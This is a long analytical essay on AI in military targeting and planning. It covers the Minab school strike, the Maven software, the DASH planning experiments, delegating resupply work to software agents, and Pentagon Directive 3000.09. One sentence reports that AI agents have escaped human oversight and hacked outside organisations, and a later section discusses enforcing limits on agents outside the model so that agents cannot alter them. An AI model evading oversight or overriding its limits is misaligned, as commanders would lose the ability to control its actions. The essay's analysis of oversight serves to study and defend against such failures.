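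In March the Pentagon opened an inquiry into the school strike under a general from outside Central Command, who submitted his findings in April. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had carried out the strike. The Pentagon has not released the findings, and in October officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Almost everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

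### Old data, human error or AI?

Every American account lists old data among the causes of the strike. Commercial satellite images show that the school was walled off from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The imagery they relied on was about seven years old, according to a later New York Times report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

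People also made choices that let the old entry through. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (CNN, July 2026) cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings were built into the platform that staff use to develop targets.

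Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had chosen to leave the team out of the planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. Wes Bryant, who worked in one of the offices that Hegseth cut, told the Associated Press that the office had stopped updating no-strike lists and that the military already knew the lists were out of date.

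The evidence that AI was at fault is weaker. No account describes Maven as inventing the target or firing at it. The site was already mislabeled in the database before it reached Maven, and it was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed intelligence work done by people. They thought software that compared satellite images, or even an internet search, might have caught the mistake.

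Officials in the Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, since the staff trusted the software to perform a check that it may not have been performing. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said the tools had already caught some anomalies. If so, the school was probably not the only doubtful entry on American target lists.

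The two reports about warnings are hard to reconcile. If the targeting platform did warn that intelligence was old, staff had some reason to expect a flag, and the failure was that commanders overrode it. If Maven showed no warning, its users may have assumed that the intelligence was approved. Both reports could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and Maven's users worked from another. The software needs improving if it gave no warning, but if commanders overrode one, the military needs a rule about who may do so and on what grounds.

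The evidence that old data and human error were causes of the strike on the school is strong, but it comes from leaks rather than a published finding. Excessive reliance on AI is a plausible contributing cause, but readers cannot yet check this. It is unproven that Maven's ranking, rather than a planner's choice, put the school on the first day's list. It is also unclear whether anyone examined a current image in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, when reviewers would normally confirm a target, or whether a civilian-harm review would have flagged the school.

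The standard third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence, might have settled some of this. Central Command had not ordered it by early July, according to Cohen. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace it. Sources also said Central Command had restricted access to the inquiry's interviews, so officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

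Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, as Human Rights Watch notes. Establishing a breach of this duty does not require a finding about AI. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to meet the duty, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

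### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That might seem to leave 86 seconds for checking each target, but it would do so only if one person checked them all in turn. Reviewers can work side by side, and the number needed at any moment is:

Reviewers at work = targets per hour × hours per review

At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets a day take 10,000 minutes of work. One desk staffed round the clock supplies 1,440 minutes a day, so seven desks can handle all 1,000 without spending less time on any of them.

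| Review time per target | Reviewers at work at any moment | People needed in eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 126 |
| 4 hours | 167 | 501 |

These are minimums, because targets arrive in bursts and some reviews run long. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times that vary around ten minutes, the average wait for a free reviewer climbs towards three hours with seven reviewers. It is about six minutes with eight and under one minute with ten. Thirty people in three shifts of ten could therefore spend an average of ten minutes on each target with almost no queue.

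The military has enough people for that. CSET's study repeats a finding that a 20-person team using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that took 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even four hours of review for every target would take only about a quarter of the staff the software reportedly saved.

By the same arithmetic, the ten people on the civilian-harm team before the cuts could have given 1,000 targets ten minutes each in about 17 hours. The one person who remained would have needed a month of ordinary working weeks. A serious study of who lives and works around a site takes longer. At four hours a target, ten people would need ten weeks. That is feasible for a target list that has existed for years but impossible if the work starts a few days before the war.

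### Where more reviewers do not help

Extra reviewers don't shorten the review of any one target. If a mobile missile launcher will drive away in eight minutes, a ten-minute review is too slow whether the headquarters has seven reviewers or seventy. Staff can save some time by running checks in parallel, so that three four-minute checks take four minutes instead of twelve, but the review will still take at least as long as its longest check.

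Some checks also depend on a few experts. If only two analysts can reliably tell an Iranian naval store from an ordinary warehouse, and each case takes them ten minutes, they can check at most 288 targets a day, even working around the clock. Generalists can handle the obvious cases and leave the doubtful ones to the experts, but this works only if the generalists recognize which cases are doubtful.

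A worse problem, as at Minab, is that all the reviewers may rely on the same wrong record. If three people work from separate sources and each misses a mistake three times in ten, all three will miss it about three times in a hundred. If they all read one database entry that says "Revolutionary Guard facility", the second and third readings add almost nothing. A reviewer who looks at a new photograph or searches for the address online is more likely to catch the mistake than several who reread the file.

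A long target list based on old records will contain many errors. The formula for stored items in the section on Operation Spiderweb gives a rough estimate of how many. If each building on a list of 1,000 changes its use at random, on average once in 100 years, about 68 of them (7 per cent) will have changed after seven years. Many of the changes will be harmless, such as a barracks that now stands empty, but a planner who knows only the average rate cannot tell which building has become a school.

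Requiring a commander's personal approval limits the pace of targeting the most. A commander who had to approve 1,000 targets in a 16-hour day would have about 58 seconds for each, without a break. Ten deputies sharing the work would have nearly ten minutes per target, but the commander would then know much less about what the force was attacking. The commander could sensibly keep personal approval for the targets where a mistake would have the worst consequences. Reviewing 50 of those at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours.

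### The case for speed

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that commanders have always had to make dangerous decisions with too little information, and that large staffs with careful procedures still make terrible mistakes. They cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software can search more data than a staff can, doesn't tire, and may detect a pattern that people miss.

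They also want faster planning for other tasks, such as ammunition resupply. The American air planning cycle starts 72 hours before the aircraft fly, so a new target may have to wait or displace another mission. A shorter cycle could let pilots act on newer intelligence, which would make some strikes more effective and safer for civilians.

Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Attacking 1,000 sites in a day rather than over a week gives the enemy less time to disperse its missiles, so the attacker can destroy more of them on the ground.

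This is a good argument for striking quickly but a much weaker one for checking targets quickly, because the planners could have spent months verifying a list and then struck everything on it in a day. The need for surprise was also limited at Minab, where the missiles arrived more than an hour and a half after the first bombs fell on Tehran. The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 shows only the difference in staff size, not whether the smaller staff makes fewer mistakes.

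CSET's study finds that the main obstacle to such software is access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and spreadsheets. It recommends connecting these sources first. Doing so would have helped at Minab, where an analyst had already recorded what the targeting staff needed to know. Proponents of speed and critics of the strike should be able to agree on this recommendation.

### The case for deliberate delay

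Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an October article for War on the Rocks, argues that Western forces cannot keep their current standard of human oversight while targeting at machine speed. That oversight developed around decisions made at human speed, but software can now deliver a judgement faster than anyone can question it. Summers wants to keep both the software and the oversight, and wants allied governments to agree now which judgements must stay human and to use AI to improve the oversight.

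He draws on British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether the force *could* lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether it *should*. A lawful strike may still turn a local community against the force, split a coalition or offend a country whose help is needed to end the war. No fixed rule determines whether the force should strike, so a database cannot hold the answer in advance.

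The aftermath of Minab supports him. Iran's football team arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins on their jackets, and Iran's negotiators in talks with Washington called their team "Minab 168", according to the Associated Press. One mistaken strike out of more than 13,000 became Iran's symbol in the negotiations. Operational art is supposed to connect strikes to outcomes of that kind, which a count of destroyed targets does not include.

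Summers is too pessimistic about fixed targets. The review arithmetic shows that a force can still check each one carefully at 1,000 a day if it adds a few dozen people. His pessimism is more justified for fleeting targets and for the policy adviser's question, which needs experienced people and often concerns the combined effect of many strikes. For example, a reviewer could find each of fifty attacks on a town's bridges and depots acceptable without ever being asked how all fifty together would affect the town.

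Delaying a strike is useful only if someone uses the time to learn something new. The school stayed on the list for years while officials, in Kaine's account, kept revalidating it as a military target. An order to wait should therefore specify the question to answer, who will answer it and what happens if no answer comes.

### Which checks belong where

A planner can sort the checks by how quickly their answers change, and can sort the stored items that units carry when they expect to lose their links in the same way.

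| Timing | Checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war, repeated at set intervals | What the building is; how old the newest image is; analysts' remarks in other systems; public records; no-strike lists; legal status; choice of weapon; hours when civilians are usually present | The answers change slowly, and many people can share the work |
| Just before the attack | Whether the target is still there; who is there now; where friendly forces are; whether the order still stands | The answers can change within minutes |
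| Wait until someone resolves it | A warning about old data; records that disagree; signs of civilian use; a target that rests on one source | A mistake may be irreversible, and a fixed target will usually still be there tomorrow |

At Minab, checks in the first row would have been enough, because commercial images showed the new walls and Iranian business listings included the school. Children and parents were gathering at the school just before the attack, so a check then might also have helped, but it would have required a camera overhead or a recent image, and someone to look at it. A force striking 1,000 targets in a day cannot count on having these for every target, which is another reason to do the slower checks early.

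Waiting has a price that planners can estimate roughly. If q is the chance that another check will show the target to be wrong, H the harm avoided by not striking it and L the military value lost through the delay, waiting is worthwhile when:

q × H > L

H and L have no common unit, so the formula can aid judgement but should not be left to software to calculate. It shows why the answer differs between targets. For a launcher about to fire, L may be many lives, and a small chance of error would not justify an hour's wait. For a building that has stood for a decade, L is often close to zero, and even a 1-in-500 chance that it is a school is a strong reason to look again. At that error rate, a force that skipped the check on 1,000 such buildings would expect to hit two schools.

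L is higher on the opening day of a war, when the enemy can still move people and equipment out of a fixed site. But planners can leave a doubtful building off the first day's list and strike the rest. Removing even 50 doubtful entries from a list of 1,000 would have cut the opening assault by 5 per cent.

Commanders in a hurry will be tempted to override the wait, as they reportedly did in February. A stale-data warning should therefore block the target until a named officer signs for it and records what newer evidence they have seen. Someone outside the team filling the list should be able to refuse the target. Officers would probably click through the warning if it appeared on half the list, so the threshold has to be high enough to keep warnings fairly rare. Doing that without hiding real problems requires keeping the data up to date.

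## Software agents in the headquarters: which planning work can be delegated

Besides choosing targets, a headquarters' staff calculate fuel needs, plan routes, assign reconnaissance aircraft and compare courses of action, meaning different ways of carrying out an operation. Armed forces are starting to give some of this work to software agents, which are AI programs that carry out a task in several steps, using other software as they go. For example, an agent told to resupply a brigade might read the stock reports, calculate the shortage, plan a route and send the order to the truck drivers.

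### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published the most widely quoted test results for AI planning. In 2025 it held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At these events, companies wrote planning software while working with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat. Each tool handled one planning step, so it did less than a full agent would.

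In April the software had to recommend actions within limits such as the rules of engagement, according to MilitarySpot. The July round focused on matching weapons to targets. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers watched crews do this unaided, then built tools to help them. The final test compared people working without the software to people using it, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

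In DASH 3, the September round, seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators to produce complete courses of action. The problems included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

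This comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told Breaking Defense that the company behind that tool had also "normalized all the data" beforehand, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026).

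The human participants worked under harder conditions. Ohlund deliberately put them under pressure with problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand and often forgot or misremembered details. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. The organisers added the effects of bad weather by hand because the simulation could not fully represent them.

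The result is still impressive for two weeks' work, and it shows that software can quickly combine many constraints once someone has put them in order. In a real headquarters, that preparation may be the harder job. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that needs four cruise missiles. The software finds two jets that can carry two missiles each, and two available pilots. But unless the squadron has shared its training records, the software cannot check whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile.

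Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would save 18 minutes, or about 7 per cent. The steps are unlikely to be equally long, but faster planning in one staff section will not help the operation much if the others work at the old speed.

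### Why the published speeds differ

Most of the other published DASH figures come from the July round. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. In *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, Freedberg calculated a 400-fold difference in time per plan from these figures. Ohlund gave a much lower figure, 16-fold, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

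| Published figure | Round | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds against 16 minutes | July | Time to produce a set of plans, a 120-fold difference |
| 400 times faster | July | Time per plan, from the same figures |
| 16 times faster | July | Speed of recommendations; calculation not explained |
| Under a minute against 19 minutes | September | Time to produce courses of action |
| "Up to 90 percent faster" | September | Calculation not explained; a cut from 19 minutes to one would be 95 per cent |

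The July plans were also less reliable. Error rates were similar to people's, and Ohlund said that one company could have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90 with a single fix. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports the general's example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The tasks were different, so the rise from 70 to 97 per cent does not measure two months' progress.

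Two of the July tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person reviewing one tool's output in the same hour would have about 0.6 seconds per solution. The software therefore ranked the solutions, and the battle manager presumably looked only at the top few. At that volume, the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of solutions.

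A later round used a more realistic scenario, in which the rules of engagement changed during play. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that operators found the tools helpful, but gives no speed or viability figures, so the round cannot confirm the September result.

### The Army War College games

The US Army War College studied how people behave when they plan with AI. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game played on 18 July 2025 during a course for officers of a theatre army, the headquarters that runs Army operations across a region. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start because of problems in earlier games.

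As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players noticed only after 30 minutes of play. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course. They call the effect anchoring, because the first proposal held back the team's later thinking.

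In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot come up with an explanation that nothing in their material suggests. The exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the students missed Taiwan too and the article does not describe anyone asking Donovan which regional issues were missing. GPT-4o was also released in 2024, and later models are far more capable.

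In an earlier experiment with theatre army staff, language models were unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about distance and terrain, and at remembering material too long to process at once. These weaknesses matter for logistics, though a planner can avoid the first two by having the model call a calculator or mapping program.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and another Army school, the Command and General Staff College, had a better experience. A paper in Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI helped novice planners there get through more work and apply doctrine more deeply in a November 2025 wargame.

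The Air Force and War College results are compatible because DASH 3 scored plans made from carefully prepared data, while the War College watched a team accept a plan that nobody had checked. A useful follow-up would give several staffs the same problem, insert faults into some of the AI's plans and count how many each staff caught. Such comparisons are rare. Scale AI, which sells these tools, concedes in *Agentic Warfare* that AI wargaming has produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchasing.

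### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026 without waiting for that evidence. The network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will first be used in military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that they will also take over tasks that people now coordinate by hand between systems and teams.

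According to the announcement quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), Agent Network does not select targets autonomously. Stanley, who runs the office, promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". As with target approval in the Iran war, this leaves the final choice to a person but lets software influence which options that person sees. The promise also covers only targeting, so it does not settle whether an agent may move a drone to another valley or supply one unit with fuel before another, although either decision could determine the outcome of a battle.

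Army Cyber Command's task force considers each task separately, asking whether an agent can do it alone or a person still needs to check the result, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command starts agents on basic work in an isolated test network, as it would new human operators, and gives them more freedom as they improve. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that none had "strayed" so far, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. But people still supervise all the agents' work, so this is limited evidence of how the agents would behave alone.

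### Three proposals for the staff

*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS report by Jensen and Strohmeyer, argues for smaller headquarters built around agents. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the present staff system, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too slow, and that large central staffs are vulnerable to Chinese missiles and cyberattacks. They compared three designs and found the one called "Adaptive" the most effective and resilient. The Pentagon office behind Agent Network paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI.

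Their plan relies on people taking over if the networks fail. Suppose 60 officers handle 60 tasks an hour, and agents let 20 officers do the same. If the agents stop, the 20 can handle only a third of the work, and they may be out of practice. A War on the Rocks article on staff size therefore proposes cutting the people who produce information but keeping most of those who coordinate it and answer for it. It also warns that an enemy could feed the software false signals and a headquarters with too few analysts might not notice.

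The second proposal, from a September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, is to command agents as subordinates. The writer has led military cyber missions and, as a hobby, runs dozens of agents that find and buy cheap AI hardware. He wants commanders to qualify each agent on real tasks, tell it their intent and trust it to act when cut off. Because an agent cannot answer for its actions, the commander would own all the risk.

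His argument for qualifying agents by task is persuasive because their abilities are uneven. He cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model could do. An officer who can plan a division's move can almost certainly add up its trucks, but a commander cannot assume the same of an agent.

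Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, starts from human responsibility. An operator can check whether software has correctly labelled an object as a tank by looking at the image, but nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work. Even the result may not show whether the plan was good, since a good plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck. Past accuracy is therefore not enough reason to trust the next plan. Pfaff wants designers to show users where the software is uncertain, preserve users' judgement, and evaluate the whole arrangement of people, data and machines by how well it adapts to events.

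Pfaff also thinks that AI is particularly valuable for forming explanations from incomplete evidence, which seems to contradict Wilcox and Metcalf. In his example, though, the software detects that some armoured vehicles are oddly spread out, soldiers suggest explanations (the vehicles may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable), and the software then searches for evidence. This division of labour would also guard against anchoring, because people form their own ideas before the software offers a solution.

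### Can a statement of intent bind software?

Mission command works because a subordinate has trained with the commander and understands what an order leaves out. If a colonel says, "Keep the northern battalion supplied, whatever it takes", a logistics officer knows not to empty the ambulances and fill them with shells. A software agent might know that too, but the colonel cannot be sure, and the order taken literally allows the agent to use the ambulances.

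The writer in War on the Rocks says his agents can follow intent, and that he learned to express it by trial and error. He works in his basement, where a misunderstanding might mean losing a graphics card. He also limits which tools the agents can use and has switches to stop them, and these controls work even if an agent misreads his instructions.

Such limits are necessary because even agents from the leading AI companies have escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations, according to The Vanguard USA.

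Commanders should therefore state their intent to guide an agent's choices and use separate software to enforce the limits. An agent may not follow an instruction such as "do not use ambulances", but the limit will still hold if the transport system rejects any order from the agent's account that includes an ambulance. The agent must also be unable to change that rule or use an officer's account.

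A fixed limit gives up part of mission command, because it will sometimes stop an agent from doing the right thing. If the ambulances are the only way to save a surrounded battalion, an officer has to decide to use them.

### When only the local model is left

A headquarters that loses its links may have to switch from a large remote model to a small one on its own server. The writer in War on the Rocks uses Qwen3.6, a Chinese model with 27 billion weights, which would take up about 13.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight. He argues that the largest model is not always the best for a mission, and that a unit can test and adjust a model it controls.

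But tests of the large model do not carry over to the small one, which may misread instructions that the large one followed. Small differences also add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes a 20-step plan without a mistake 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, that falls to 36 per cent. If an automatic check catches nine out of ten mistakes and the agent then corrects them, the weaker model's figure rises to 90 per cent, better than the stronger model without checks. (The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent.)

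An isolated headquarters should therefore reduce an agent's authority when the agent switches to a local model, unless the staff have already tested that model on the same task. The headquarters should also store the limits on the agent's authority outside the model, because two days of reports could exceed what a small model can process at once, and it might lose the instructions it received at the start.

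The staff need practice with the small local model, and with no model at all. If they use only the large model until an attack, they will have to learn the small one's faults during the attack.

### Sorting the work by its mistakes

Whether to delegate a task to an agent should depend more on how soon someone would notice a mistake and whether they could undo it than on how difficult the task is.

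| Task | Would anyone notice a mistake? | Can they undo it? | Reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | Invented facts, perhaps; omissions only by reading the originals | Yes, until someone acts on the summary | Write it, with links to the originals |
| Fuel calculation | Yes, by running a separate calculation | Yes, until the trucks leave | Do it alone, with an automatic check |
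| Route planning | Often, on a current map; not if a bridge has just collapsed | Yes, before departure | Propose routes; use only approved roads |
| Moving supplies | Usually when the load arrives, or doesn't | Partly, at a cost in time, fuel and danger to drivers | Send loads within fixed limits |
| Assigning sensors | Rarely, because nobody sees what the sensor missed | The sensor can move back, but the missed moment is gone | Fill gaps; ask before leaving a watched area |
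| Changing priorities | Slowly, as other plans change to match | Hard once units have acted | Recommend only |
| Choosing targets | Perhaps only after the strike | No, if people have died | Recommend only, with human checks |

Summarising and assigning sensors are both riskier than they look. A summary that omits a warning can mislead everyone who relies on it, and if an agent moves a drone away from a road just before an enemy column passes, the record may show nothing wrong. Fuel calculation has more direct consequences than summarising but is easier to check.

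Time can move a task from one category to another. A mistake is recoverable if:

Time to notice + time to correct < time until harm

Suppose an officer checks the agent's fuel orders every two hours and needs half an hour to correct one. The officer can fix a mistake in an order for trucks that leave in six hours. If the trucks leave in one hour, the officer may find the mistake after they have gone, so someone should check that order before the agent sends it.

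Officials report large time savings on routine work. An agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and another cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. These figures come from the developers and do not include error rates. The agents save time overall only if checking and correcting their output takes less time than they free up.

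### A resupply plan for 48 hours without contact

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break down ammunition resupply into forecasting demand, collecting stock reports, ordering shells and planning their delivery. Companies such as UPS and FedEx already automate similar scheduling, but they don't deliver under enemy fire. The Army's stock reports also have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

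Imagine a brigade that loses contact with its division for 48 hours but can still reach its three artillery units by radio. Its supply point holds 2,400 shells. The commander reserves 600 for emergencies, which leaves 1,800 for the agent to distribute. Each unit should have at least 200 shells left at the end. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Unit | Shells now | Expected use in 48 hours | Shells to deliver |
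|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 | 800 | 700 |
| Centre | 500 | 600 | 300 |
| South | 600 | 400 | 0 |

At 100 shells per truck, the agent needs to send seven loads north and three to the centre. The northern unit uses 400 shells a day, so it would run out after 18 hours. If it has 20 per cent fewer shells than it reported, it would run out after a little over 14 hours. The agent should therefore get the first load there within 12 hours.

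The commander sets limits that the transport software enforces. The agent may not:

- touch the reserve of 600 shells;
- use ambulances or fuel trucks;
- send trucks along roads that engineers have not cleared in the past 12 hours;
- change which unit has priority;
- increase a unit's planned deliveries by more than half;
- send any new load after the 48 hours are up.

Some events require a human decision even if the agent stays within these limits. They include an attack on a convoy, a truck running more than two hours late, a unit changing position, a stock report that differs sharply from the number of shells fired, and a restart or change of the AI model.

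After 20 hours, the northern unit reports that it is firing twice as fast as expected. At that rate it will need about 470 more shells than planned by the end, or five extra truckloads (500 shells). The agent has 800 shells left to distribute, but sending 500 would be a 71 per cent increase on the planned 700, so it has to ask the logistics officer. The officer calls the unit and learns whether it is facing a major attack or someone has counted the same firing twice. If it is a major attack, the commander may want to release some of the reserve or move guns as well as shells, which the agent could not have decided.

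The commander also has to decide what the agent should do if nobody answers its question. It should continue the deliveries that a person has already approved and start no others. This is better than simply stopping every truck, which could leave the northern guns without ammunition. If the unanswered question is about the safety of the road, however, the trucks should stop.

The agent's stock table also needs protection, because it shows which unit will run out of shells first and when the next trucks will arrive. That would be more useful to an enemy than any single unit's report. When contact returns, the brigade should report its actual deliveries to the division before either headquarters orders more, because the division may have made its own plan from two-day-old figures.

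At this scale, the agent doesn't need to be given authority to send trucks. The original plan has only ten loads, and an officer who spent five minutes checking each would need 50 minutes over two days. The agent could do the calculations and update them with every report, while the officer decided whether each load should leave. A division with 300 loads would need 25 hours of checking in the same period, more than one officer could reasonably do. It could assign a second officer or let the agent send the routine loads, and the choice should depend on how often the officers' checks have found a mistake.

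## Written limits on delegation: directives, treaties and supplier contracts

The commander in the resupply example wrote limits for one agent in one brigade. Government directives, treaties and supplier contracts set limits for whole classes of weapons or software. Like the commander, the people who write them have to decide in advance what a machine may do when nobody can reach it.

The best-known American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It replaced the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which had the same number. Much of the text is a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban them or require a human to approve every shot, though people often describe it that way. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the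 development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

### What "appropriate" judgement means

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association noted, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the failure to clarify the term a missed opportunity.

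The 2023 text hints at when the judgement can take place. Before development, senior officials check that people can exercise it in the "planning and employment processes for the weapon". The 2012 version of this check mentioned only the use of force. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any enemy tank in a named valley between two and three o'clock. The commander has judged the place, the time and the type of target but will never see the particular tank that the drone attacks. Officials could find that appropriate in an empty valley but not in a suburb.

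This flexibility has a reasonable purpose, since an interceptor facing a missile needs different rules from a drone over a town. But it also means outsiders cannot tell which weapons would fail the test.

The directive distinguishes more precisely between autonomous weapons, which can choose their own targets once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

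| Weapon or software | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Battery firing automatically at missiles aimed at a staffed base, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed, because of an exemption for local defence |
| Drone that searches a road for any military truck | Autonomous | Before development and again before fielding |
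| Separate software that ranks targets for a staff | Not a weapon system | Not needed |
| Agent that attacks computer networks | Outside the directive | Not needed |

The examples apply the directive's definitions and are not Pentagon rulings. The fourth row shows a large gap, because software can shape a thousand strikes without counting as a weapon. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. As the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out, it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

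The line between the first and third rows depends on what the armed forces intend. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine restricts how crews use them. Such a restriction can work well, but a crew that is cut off and in danger of losing its position may be tempted to ignore it.

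### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve any autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it before fielding.

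In the first review, reviewers check the testing plans, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether the design keeps attacks within the intended time and area. They also need a preliminary legal review. The second review requires trained operators, a completed legal review and evidence from realistic tests. Engineers must also have shown they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does not behave as intended.

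A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. An update that let a drone search for targets, when before it could only finish attacks, would require a new review. Updating the recognition model every two weeks might not, although many small updates could together produce a very different weapon. The directive separately requires testing after changes, but it does not set a number of updates after which officials must review the weapon again.

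The exemptions mostly cover defence against sudden or massed attacks. In 2023 the Pentagon extended them to weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, provided that an operator supervises the weapons and they target equipment, not people. Breaking Defense reported that experts thought the revision clarified the rules without adding major new limits.

Unlike many of the older exemptions, this one depends on a working link. A sailor can supervise a gun on the same ship from a console, but an operator on shore can supervise a gun on an uncrewed boat only by radio. If the radio fails, the operator can no longer stop the gun, and the directive does not specify whether the gun must then stop firing.

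The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The 2012 text did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction, but another paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews.

### The sentence about lost communications

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. A drone that lost contact could therefore finish attacking a truck its operator had chosen, but could not look for another. The 2023 text does not include this wording.

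The omitted sentence was only one of the conditions for avoiding senior review, so a service that wanted a drone to search after losing its link could still ask for approval. Under the 2023 text, such a drone has an autonomous mode and normally needs the same approval.

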